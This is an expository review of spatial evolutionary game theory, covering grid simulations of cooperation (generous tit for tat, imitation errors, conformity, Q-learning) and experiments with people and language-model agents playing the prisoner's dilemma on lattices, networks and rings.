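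When players averaged payoffs over many periods, past losses to defectors counted fully, so cooperation needed a smaller loss S or a lower temptation T to survive. Cooperation also shrank gradually as players copied from a wider area. Kirchkamp (1995), in *Asynchronous Evolution of Pairs*, isolates the effect of local copying by replacing the grid with permanent pairs. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2 and S = −1, full cooperation becomes stable once players whose partner uses the other strategy switch more than a third faster than everyone else.

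In grid simulations of coordination games such as the stag hunt, players using the automata nearly always settled on the same move. The boundary between full cooperation and full defection lay between the lines for risk dominance and payoff dominance, so cooperation won some games in which defection was less risky. The same happens when players copy plain strategies.

### More forgiveness on a grid

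Tit for tat performs poorly when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move 1% of the time, a single accidental defection leads to a long series of retaliations. In the long run they cooperate only half the time and, in the textbook game, earn 0.625 per round instead of nearly 1.

In 1992, Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that "generous tit for tat", a more forgiving version of tit for tat, wins in a well-mixed population with such errors. It almost always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1/3. Two such players still cooperate about 97% of the time.

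Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, moved this competition to a 100 by 100 grid with the copy-the-best rule. A player cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and q after the partner defects. Grim used 121 combinations of p and q, from almost constant defection to almost constant cooperation.

When all 121 strategies started together, the usual winner forgave only 10% of defections. The more generous strategies had died out before they could benefit from the decline of defectors. In the well-mixed calculation, the share of a strategy with q = 0.3 falls to less than a trillionth of its starting value before recovering. In a population of 10,000, that share would be less than one individual, so the strategy could not recover.

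Grim ran only eight strategies at a time to give each a fair chance, and replaced each extinct one with another chosen at random. The winners now usually forgave 40% to 60% of defections. In another version, he added a cluster of six players with a random strategy in each generation, and the winners forgave 50% or 60%.

Clusters explain the difference from the well-mixed result. Generous tit for tat, with q = 1/3, can resist any single invader on the grid, but a cluster of as few as four players with q = 0.5 can take over from it. Grim found by computer search that the best strategy able to resist conquest by small clusters, which he calls "bending over backwards", has a q of about 2/3, twice that of generous tit for tat.

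The same value of 2/3 follows from the scores on a straight border with players who always defect, if each player has eight neighbours. A player who forgives with probability q cooperates with a defector in a fraction q of rounds. Without errors, it scores 5 − 1.5q, and the defector facing it scores 6q. The forgiving player scores higher only when q is below 2/3, so above that value its strategy can no longer regain territory. This may only partly explain the value, because Grim also tested invaders that do not always defect.

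These generous strategies still did well when only a random half or quarter of players updated in each generation, though Grim describes this check as limited. All his runs used the same payoffs and a form of copy-the-best updating, which already favours cooperative clusters.

### Copying mistakes and conformity

Errors in copying can help cooperation even when players have no memory. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) had players use proportional imitation with probability ρ at each revision and copy-the-best otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = −0.7 on an eight-neighbour grid, each rule alone led to full defection, but the mixture led to almost full cooperation over a wide range of ρ.

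Under copy-the-best, a straight border stands still at these payoffs. The border cooperators score 2.9 and the border defectors 3.3, so the defectors stay as they are, and the cooperators keep cooperating because those behind them score 8. Occasional use of proportional imitation sets the border in motion:

1. A border cooperator copies a defector. Some defectors beyond it lose a cooperating neighbour and now score 2.2.
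2. One of these defectors copies a nearby border cooperator that still scores 2.9.
3. This recruit gives another border cooperator a sixth cooperating neighbour, which raises its score to 4.6. The defector facing it now has four cooperating neighbours and scores 4.4.
4. That defector copies the best score nearby, 4.6, and becomes a cooperator. The same thing then happens to the next defector along the border, and the whole row can switch.

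The last step works when 6 + 2S > 4T, which is equivalent to 2T − S < 3. With a little proportional imitation, the line 2T − S = 3 replaces T − S = 5/3 as the main boundary of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma square. The two lines cross at T = 4/3. Below that temptation, cooperation extends to games in which defectors inflict large losses. Above it, an uneven border can let defectors invade.

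Roca and colleagues found that the mixture also produced nearly full cooperation in the stag hunt on grids. This happened with both synchronous and asynchronous updating, and even when the occasional mistake was to copy a random neighbour. Very rare mistakes took a long time to help, because two have to happen close together.

Conformity has the opposite effect on borders. A conformist ignores payoffs and adopts the strategy that most of its neighbours use. On an uneven border, payoff-driven players may copy a defector that has cooperators on three sides. A conformist in that defector's position would cooperate, which straightens the border.

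Conformity alone favours neither strategy, since it converts a lone cooperator as readily as a lone defector. In 2015, Szolnoki and Perc mixed conformists with payoff-driven players and found that a suitable share of conformists helped clusters of cooperators expand. The conformists kept the cluster borders smooth, and the payoff-driven players gave cooperation its advantage. This benefit may not extend to the snowdrift game, where a conformist would break up a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors.

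### Target scores

Players can also revise their strategies without looking at their neighbours' scores. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player keeps its strategy if its score reaches a target, called its aspiration level, and switches otherwise. In a repeated game between two players, a target between 0 and 1 gives the strategy known as Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round.

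The level of the target matters a great deal on a grid. Take the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and four neighbours. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours scores n and a defector scores 1.5n. The table shows how many cooperating neighbours each needs to reach its target, and the smallest share of cooperators with which everyone can be satisfied:

| Target score | Cooperator needs | Defector needs | Smallest share of cooperators |
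|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Above 4 | Impossible | 3 or more | No such arrangement |

The shares follow from counting neighbours. If a fraction x of players cooperate, players have 4x cooperating neighbours on average. If every player needs at least two, x must be at least one half.

With a target of 0, nobody ever switches, so the starting pattern remains. With a target above 4, even players surrounded by cooperators give up cooperating. With a target of 4, only full cooperation can last, but one accidental defection lowers four neighbours' scores to 3 and makes them switch too. With a target of 2 or 3, players leave full defection, but an accidental defection among cooperators does not spread because the neighbours are still satisfied with a score of 3. This argument does not establish how often a random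 start would lead to a lasting arrangement.

In all four games, players score 1 per interaction under full cooperation and 0 under full defection, so any target between these values preserves full cooperation and breaks up full defection. Copying can never break up full defection. In the snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, a total target of up to 2 also preserves the checkerboard, where cooperators score a total of 2 and defectors 6.

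### Learning to divide the roles

Win-stay, lose-shift uses only the latest score, whereas players using Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, build up estimates from many rounds. *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies Q-learning to the shovelling version of the snowdrift game, with T + S = 2. Each player has a table with a value for cooperating and a value for defecting in every state, where the state is the player's own move and the number of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. The player chooses at random 1% of the time and otherwise chooses the move with the higher value.

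After each round, the player updates the value Q(s, a) of the move a it made in state s:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the player's average payoff per game, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in its new state. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose T = 1.5, S = 0.5, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. A player cooperates, as do two of its four neighbours, so r = (2 + 2 × 0.5)/4 = 0.75. If the value of cooperating in the player's current state was 0.8 and the best value in its new state is 1, the value of cooperating rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.845. This update does not depend on the neighbours' payoffs.

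On a four-neighbour grid of 10,000 players, large checkerboard areas formed, with narrow walls where neighbouring areas were out of step. Such patterns are rare under copying rules. On lattices with triangles, three mutual neighbours cannot all make different moves, so several patterns are possible. As T rose, the share of cooperators stayed nearly flat while one pattern dominated, and the share fell as another pattern took over.

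Ding and colleagues calculated when a pattern can recover from a single random move. If each player has k neighbours, of whom m cooperate around a cooperator and n around a defector, the pattern is stable when

1 + (k − n + α)/(k − α) ≤ T ≤ 1 + (k − m)/(k − α)

In patterns where players of one type have different numbers of cooperating neighbours, the largest m and the smallest n set the limits. The formula then gives these ranges for the eight-neighbour grid:

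| Pattern | Share of cooperators | Stable T at α = 0.1 | Stable T at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate defectors among cooperators | 3/4 | 1.01 to 1.25 | 1.07 to 1.27 |
| Alternating rows | 1/2 | 1.27 to 1.76 | 1.33 to 1.80 |
| Separate cooperators among defectors | 1/4 | 1.77 to 2 | 1.87 to 2 |

When the learning rate α is close to 0, alternating rows are stable from T = 1.25 to 1.75, the same range as under best response. Slow learners average over many rounds, so they eventually choose the move with the higher payoff against their usual neighbourhood. At a higher learning rate, one unusual move by a neighbour can change a player's decision, and gaps appear between the stable ranges. In those gaps, patches of two patterns coexist with disordered areas.

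The formula does not include γ, the weight on the future. Its predictions matched most of the simulations but failed in two situations. With α = 0.9, players reacted so strongly to their neighbours that ordered areas could not grow on lattices with triangles. With γ = 0.9 and high T, disordered areas persisted on every lattice. The prediction probably failed here because the calculation assumes that players return to their old moves after one step.

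### Learners in the prisoner's dilemma

In the snowdrift game, players who learn from immediate rewards come to divide the roles with their neighbours, so that one cooperates while the other defects. In the stag hunt, such players would learn to match most of their neighbours, so slow learners should leave many straight borders between cooperators and defectors in place, as happens under best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff in every round, so players who ignore the future (γ = 0) learn to defect. Players learn to cooperate only if they give weight to later rounds, in which neighbours may respond to a defection.

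Many models therefore use a high γ. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) examines how much information learners need. It sets γ at 0.9, α at 0.1 and random moves at 1% on a 50 by 50 grid. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten rounds away still counts for 35% of its size.

Players on a grid who learn by reinforcement can keep cooperating at temptations that would eliminate cooperators if players copied one another. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied such learners on a lattice with some empty sites. At every density of players, cooperation did not fall to zero as the temptation T rose, and the population settled into a mixture of cooperation and defection. The proposed explanation is that players learn that they earn nothing when everyone defects, however large T is.

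Cooperation also increased steadily as the lattice became emptier, which the study links to players being isolated. Part of that increase may have little to do with the dilemma, because a player without neighbours earns nothing from either move and so has no reason to learn to defect. On a four-neighbour grid, about 6% of players have no neighbours when half the sites are empty, and about two thirds have none when 90% are empty.

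Q-learners may also come to behave much like the conditional players described earlier. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) mixes Q-learners with players who follow a fixed conditional rule, and reports that the Q-learners often show a flexible form of conditional cooperation.

Several models from 2026 add reputation to games on a four-neighbour grid. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, reputation affects how often players experiment. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* also combines reputation with Q-learning, in runs of 100,000 steps. Both papers use the weak prisoner's dilemma.

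*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) uses reputation to change the reward players learn from. Cooperating raises a player's reputation and defecting lowers it. Players learn mainly from their own payoffs where local reputation is low, and give more weight to their neighbours' average payoff where it is high.

Including neighbours' payoffs in a player's reward can remove the dilemma. With T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, a player with four neighbours gains a total of 0.4 by defecting instead of cooperating, and each neighbour loses 1.1. If the neighbours' average payoff has a weight of more than 27% in the player's reward, cooperating gives the higher reward even in a single round. Cooperation in such a model may therefore come from the altered reward as much as from learning or the grid.

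## What people do when they play on a grid

Researchers can test two predictions from models in which players copy better scorers. First, if clusters protect cooperators, people who keep the same neighbours should cooperate more than people whose neighbours change every round. Second, people who change their move should tend to copy neighbours who earned more. The first prediction depends heavily on the copying rule, because some rules support almost no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on a grid.

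In the main experiments, people sit at separate computers and do not know who their neighbours are. In each round, everyone chooses at the same time one move to use against all their neighbours, then sees what the neighbours did and usually what they earned. The points or cents each person earns determine their pay.

### Fixed and changing neighbours

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tested both predictions with 400 biology students in 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 by 4 grid with joined edges and four neighbours per player. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. A defector who met a cooperator earned 40 cents, and the cooperator earned nothing. These payoffs rescale to T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. In 15 groups, everyone kept the same neighbours. In the other ten, the computer moved everyone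 to a random position before each round, and the students knew this.

Cooperation started at about 70% in both versions and then declined. Fixed neighbours made no significant difference, and stable clusters of cooperators did not form.

At first, 62% of choices agreed with copy-the-best. The share that disagreed started at 38% and shrank by about 4% of its value each round, to about 15% by the end. A random choice between the two moves agrees with copy-the-best half the time, so the share of random choices in the fitted model is twice the share that disagreed, or 76% at first and 30% at the end. With that much randomness, simulations gave almost the same level of cooperation for fixed and changing neighbours.

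The clearest evidence of random switching comes from players who had made the same move as all four neighbours, and so had no different move to copy. Cooperators in this position switched to defection 28% of the time (in only 45 cases), and defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time (in 1,400 cases). If every cooperator switched 28% of the time, a block of four cooperators would survive one round intact only 27% of the time, even without defectors nearby.

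Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi rule, estimating β = 1.20, and found that players were more likely to switch when a neighbour using the other move had a larger lead. If β refers to scores in euros, the noise level K is about 0.83 euros, or roughly 4 after rescaling. At that noise level, four-neighbour grids support almost no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

*The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the study, attributes the lack of cooperation to this exploratory behaviour, but only over the time spans experiments can cover. A later analysis, *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found that people also changed their moves in much the same way whether or not their neighbours were fixed.

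### Moody conditional cooperation

A grid of 16 players leaves little room for clusters. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) therefore placed 169 students on a 13 by 13 grid, each with eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting on a cooperator paid 10, and meeting a defector paid nothing. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.43. When they simulated copy-the-best on the same grid, cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting arrangement.

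The students first played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours. Cooperation started above 50% and settled at a low level after about 25 rounds. In the next 60 rounds their neighbours changed every time, and cooperation stayed around 20%. They then played 58 rounds with new fixed neighbours. Cooperation jumped to 32% before falling to about the level seen with changing neighbours. The students apparently tried to restart cooperation when they could expect to meet the same neighbours again, but it did not last. They played all three parts in this order, so their growing experience could also have affected the results.

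More than 70% of choices agreed with the copy-the-best rule. But about as many agreed by chance when Grujić and colleagues shuffled the players' positions in the data and kept each player's sequence of moves. In the questionnaires, no player said they had copied their best-scoring neighbour.

A player's own last move combined with the neighbours' last moves predicted the next move better. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the final part, their chance of cooperating again exceeded 50% when at least three of the eight neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern "moody conditional cooperation", treating a player's last move as a mood.

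In the final part, 91 of the 169 students followed the moody pattern, 69 always or mostly defected, and nine always or mostly cooperated. The three groups earned similar amounts, so players had little reason to change type. When neighbours changed every round, players who had just cooperated were no longer more likely to cooperate again after seeing more cooperation around them. This suggests that moody players were reciprocating with particular neighbours.

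### What a grid does when players are moody

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, turned the pattern into a rule for simulations. If a fraction c of a player's neighbours cooperated in the last round, a moody player's chance of cooperating is

0.38 + 0.62c after cooperating

0.15 − 0.10c after defecting

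| Neighbours who cooperated | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Half | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.05 |

In a well-mixed population of only moody players, cooperation is steady when

c = c(0.38 + 0.62c) + (1 − c)(0.15 − 0.10c)

The two solutions are c = 1 and c = 0.21. Full cooperation is unstable, because a few defections lead to more. The population therefore settles at about 21% cooperation, close to the level in the experiment.

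The simulations used 10,000 players, with various proportions of moody players, habitual cooperators and habitual defectors. For any mix, cooperation reached the same level on a square lattice, a random network and a scale-free network as in a well-mixed population. Moody players respond only to moves, not to scores, so the high scores of clusters and hubs no longer help cooperation spread. The network did affect how earnings were distributed. Payoffs enter the model only through the fitted probabilities, so the model cannot predict how people would behave at other values of T or S.

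*Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) adds that predicted cooperation is about 35% on any network if people respond to the share of their neighbours who cooperate. If they respond to the number instead, the prediction rises from about 33% with four neighbours per player to 40% with 16.

Moody conditional cooperation may come from reinforcement learning, which was the only dynamic tested in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) that made it evolutionarily stable. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* describes another pattern, in which simulated learners stop cooperating when nearly all their neighbours cooperate, because defecting then earns the most.

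### A lattice and a network with hubs

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues tested the prediction that the network makes no difference in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). They recruited 1,229 pupils from 42 Spanish schools and placed 625 on a 25 by 25 grid, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on a network where each had between two and 16. The payoffs were again in the ratio 7 to 10 to 0. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with neighbours who changed every round.

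Cooperation followed nearly identical curves on both networks, starting at about 60%, soon falling to 40% and then drifting towards 30%. Pupils showed the moody pattern on both networks, and the payoff differences they saw did not predict their next move. Cooperation showed no significant trend with a player's number of neighbours, although there were too few hubs to measure their behaviour precisely.

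This is weaker evidence against the theory that hubs promote cooperation than it appears, because the screens showed each neighbour's payoff divided by that neighbour's number of links. In the models, this division removes the hubs' advantage, so even pupils who copied the highest score they saw would have had no special reason to copy a hub.

The comparison between fixed and changing neighbours is also unclear. On the grid, cooperation averaged 36.8% with fixed neighbours and 29.2% with changing ones. On the network with hubs, the averages were 40.5% and 32.2%. But the pupils always played with fixed neighbours first, when they had no experience and began by cooperating a lot, so the gap of about eight percentage points may have nothing to do with the network.

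These data are also consistent with more than one rule for how people play. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fitted the data from both networks with a model in which players weigh self-interest against a wish to conform. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the slow decline to moody players gradually becoming defectors, a change the moody model leaves out because its probabilities are fixed.

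### Stable cooperation on rings

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had used payoffs for which theory predicted no benefit from a network. They arranged people in rings to test the theory's condition that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours, k. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points.

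In their first experiment, 109 people at Yale, in sessions of about eight, played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a b/c of 6, which gives T = 1.2 and S = −0.2. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours and declined when positions changed every round. Each person played only one version, unlike in the two large lattice experiments, so experience with one version could not affect behaviour in the other.

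For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online to play 15 rounds in groups of about 24. They combined two, four or six neighbours (k) with b/c ratios of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised in the three combinations where b/c was greater than k, and kept declining in the other six. When they reshuffled positions in the three favourable combinations, cooperation declined there too. When neighbours stayed fixed in those three, cooperators clustered together, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

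The rate of spontaneous switching also depended on the game. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time in the favourable combinations and 14.1% in the others. Rand and colleagues suggest that the high rate Traulsen and colleagues found may have been a reasonable response to unfavourable payoffs. Random switching may therefore contribute to the failure of cooperation and also partly result from it.

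The results support the condition b/c > k, but not necessarily the copying process behind it. When b/c is greater than k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the whole cost of cooperating. For example, with four neighbours and a ratio of 6, a cooperator gives up 40 points and receives 60 from each neighbour who cooperates. As Rand and colleagues acknowledge, people would therefore produce the same pattern if they kept cooperating as long as they did not lose by it. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) attributes cooperation on networks to direct reciprocity between fixed neighbours, and points out that the ring experiments did not document people behaving like the copying players in the theory. Two of the three favourable combinations had only two neighbours per player, which also makes it easier to reward or punish a particular neighbour.

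### Whether the ratio explains the earlier failures

The condition can also apply to games other than simple costly helping. With the payoffs used here, the equivalent of b/c is (1 + T − S)/(T − S − 1), which gives 5.67 for the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.43. That is too low for the eight neighbours in the 2010 experiment but high enough for the four in the 2012 lattice. Rand and colleagues respond that the 2012 experiment had only one group per network and that school pupils may experiment more than adults. They also cite a 2007 experiment by Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel that met the condition without producing stable cooperation, but its players had to work out the payoffs.

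Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, chose payoffs that satisfied the condition. Their 144 participants played 50 rounds on 4 by 4 grids, with four neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 (T = 1.25 and S = −0.25). Cooperation still fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned more than cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts concluded that the condition may need revision.

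However, b/c > k applies only to large populations. For a finite group of N players, Allen and colleagues' threshold of (N − 2)/(N/k − 2) is higher. It also applies to rings, and changes the comparison considerably:

| Experiment | Players per group | Neighbours | Ratio used | Ratio required | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
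| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | Declined |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Declined |

With only 16 players, the 2020 experiment needed a ratio above 7, so its result does not contradict the theory. The 2012 lattice is the one clear exception in the table. The condition therefore accounts for most of these results, including Suri and Watts's null result in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011). They found that five network shapes had no significant effect on what 24 people contributed to a shared pot. According to Rand and colleagues, each player had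 five neighbours and the effective ratio was only 2.67.

But the theory concerns a lone cooperator's chance of taking over, and does not predict what share of people will cooperate or that cooperation will be stable over 15 or 50 rounds. In addition, all the stable results in the table come from rings. A more decisive test would use several large lattices with a ratio well above the threshold, and different people in the reshuffled control.

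The 2020 experiment also gives the best evidence that people respond to neighbours' scores. In five of the nine groups, players saw how much their neighbours had earned, and in the other four they saw only their neighbours' moves. When a neighbour's lead increased by 10 points, the odds of switching rose by about 90% in the groups that saw earnings, compared with 30% in the groups that did not. Players in both versions showed the moody pattern, so people may respond to both moves and payoffs. Grujić and Lenaerts caution that a large gap may provoke an emotional reaction instead of deliberate copying. They counted every decision as a separate observation, although players in the same group influence each other, so the effect is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

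### The other games, and simulated people

These experiments all used prisoner's dilemmas or closely related public goods games. The two large lattice experiments set S to 0, the border with the snowdrift game, but neither used payoffs that make cooperating with a defector better than defecting. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people playing a snowdrift game would form the thin branches that copying produces or the divided roles that best response produces.

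The most relevant evidence for the stag hunt is the 1998 coordination experiment in which neighbours around a circle settled on the risk-dominant choice. This result fits best response better than copying. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* cites another coordination experiment, but the players in that experiment could move, so it does not isolate the effect of fixed neighbours.

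In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues replayed the 2012 experiment with language models in place of the pupils. They tested nine open-weight models and did most of the study with the one whose average cooperation was closest to the pupils'. Like the pupils', its cooperation fell early and then stabilised, at similar levels on the lattice and the network with hubs.

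The model's individual players behaved much less like people. On the lattice, the standard deviation of players' cooperation rates was 0.170 for the pupils and 0.069 for the model. The model's figure is close to the 0.064 or so expected over 51 rounds if every player cooperated at random 29% of the time, the model's average. The model's players also responded to their neighbours differently from the pupils, especially after cooperating. Making 20% of the players choose at random brought some results closer to the pupils' but did not reproduce the pupils' decision rule. A simulation can therefore match the average level of cooperation on a grid without explaining why people cooperate.

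### Populations that inherit their strategies

The experiments test how people revise their decisions. In a biological population, strategies can instead spread by reproduction. A bacterium that outgrows its neighbours spreads its strategy without observing their scores or choosing to copy anyone. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to humans, and Grujić and colleagues write that the Nowak-May model may still apply to bacteria.

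Traulsen and colleagues compare random switching to mutation, but people switched in about a quarter of the cases where all their neighbors had made the same move as they had. Clusters could last much longer in a population where offspring nearly always inherit the parent's strategy, so the failure of clusters among students is weak evidence about microbes.

The same limit applies to the positive results. Stable cooperation among people on a ring could come from reciprocity, in which players respond to what their neighbours did, so it would not show that organisms with fixed, inherited strategies can sustain cooperation at the same ratio of benefit to cost. To test that, researchers would need to vary how far organisms and their offspring spread, and measure whether cooperative types leave more descendants when they stay close together.
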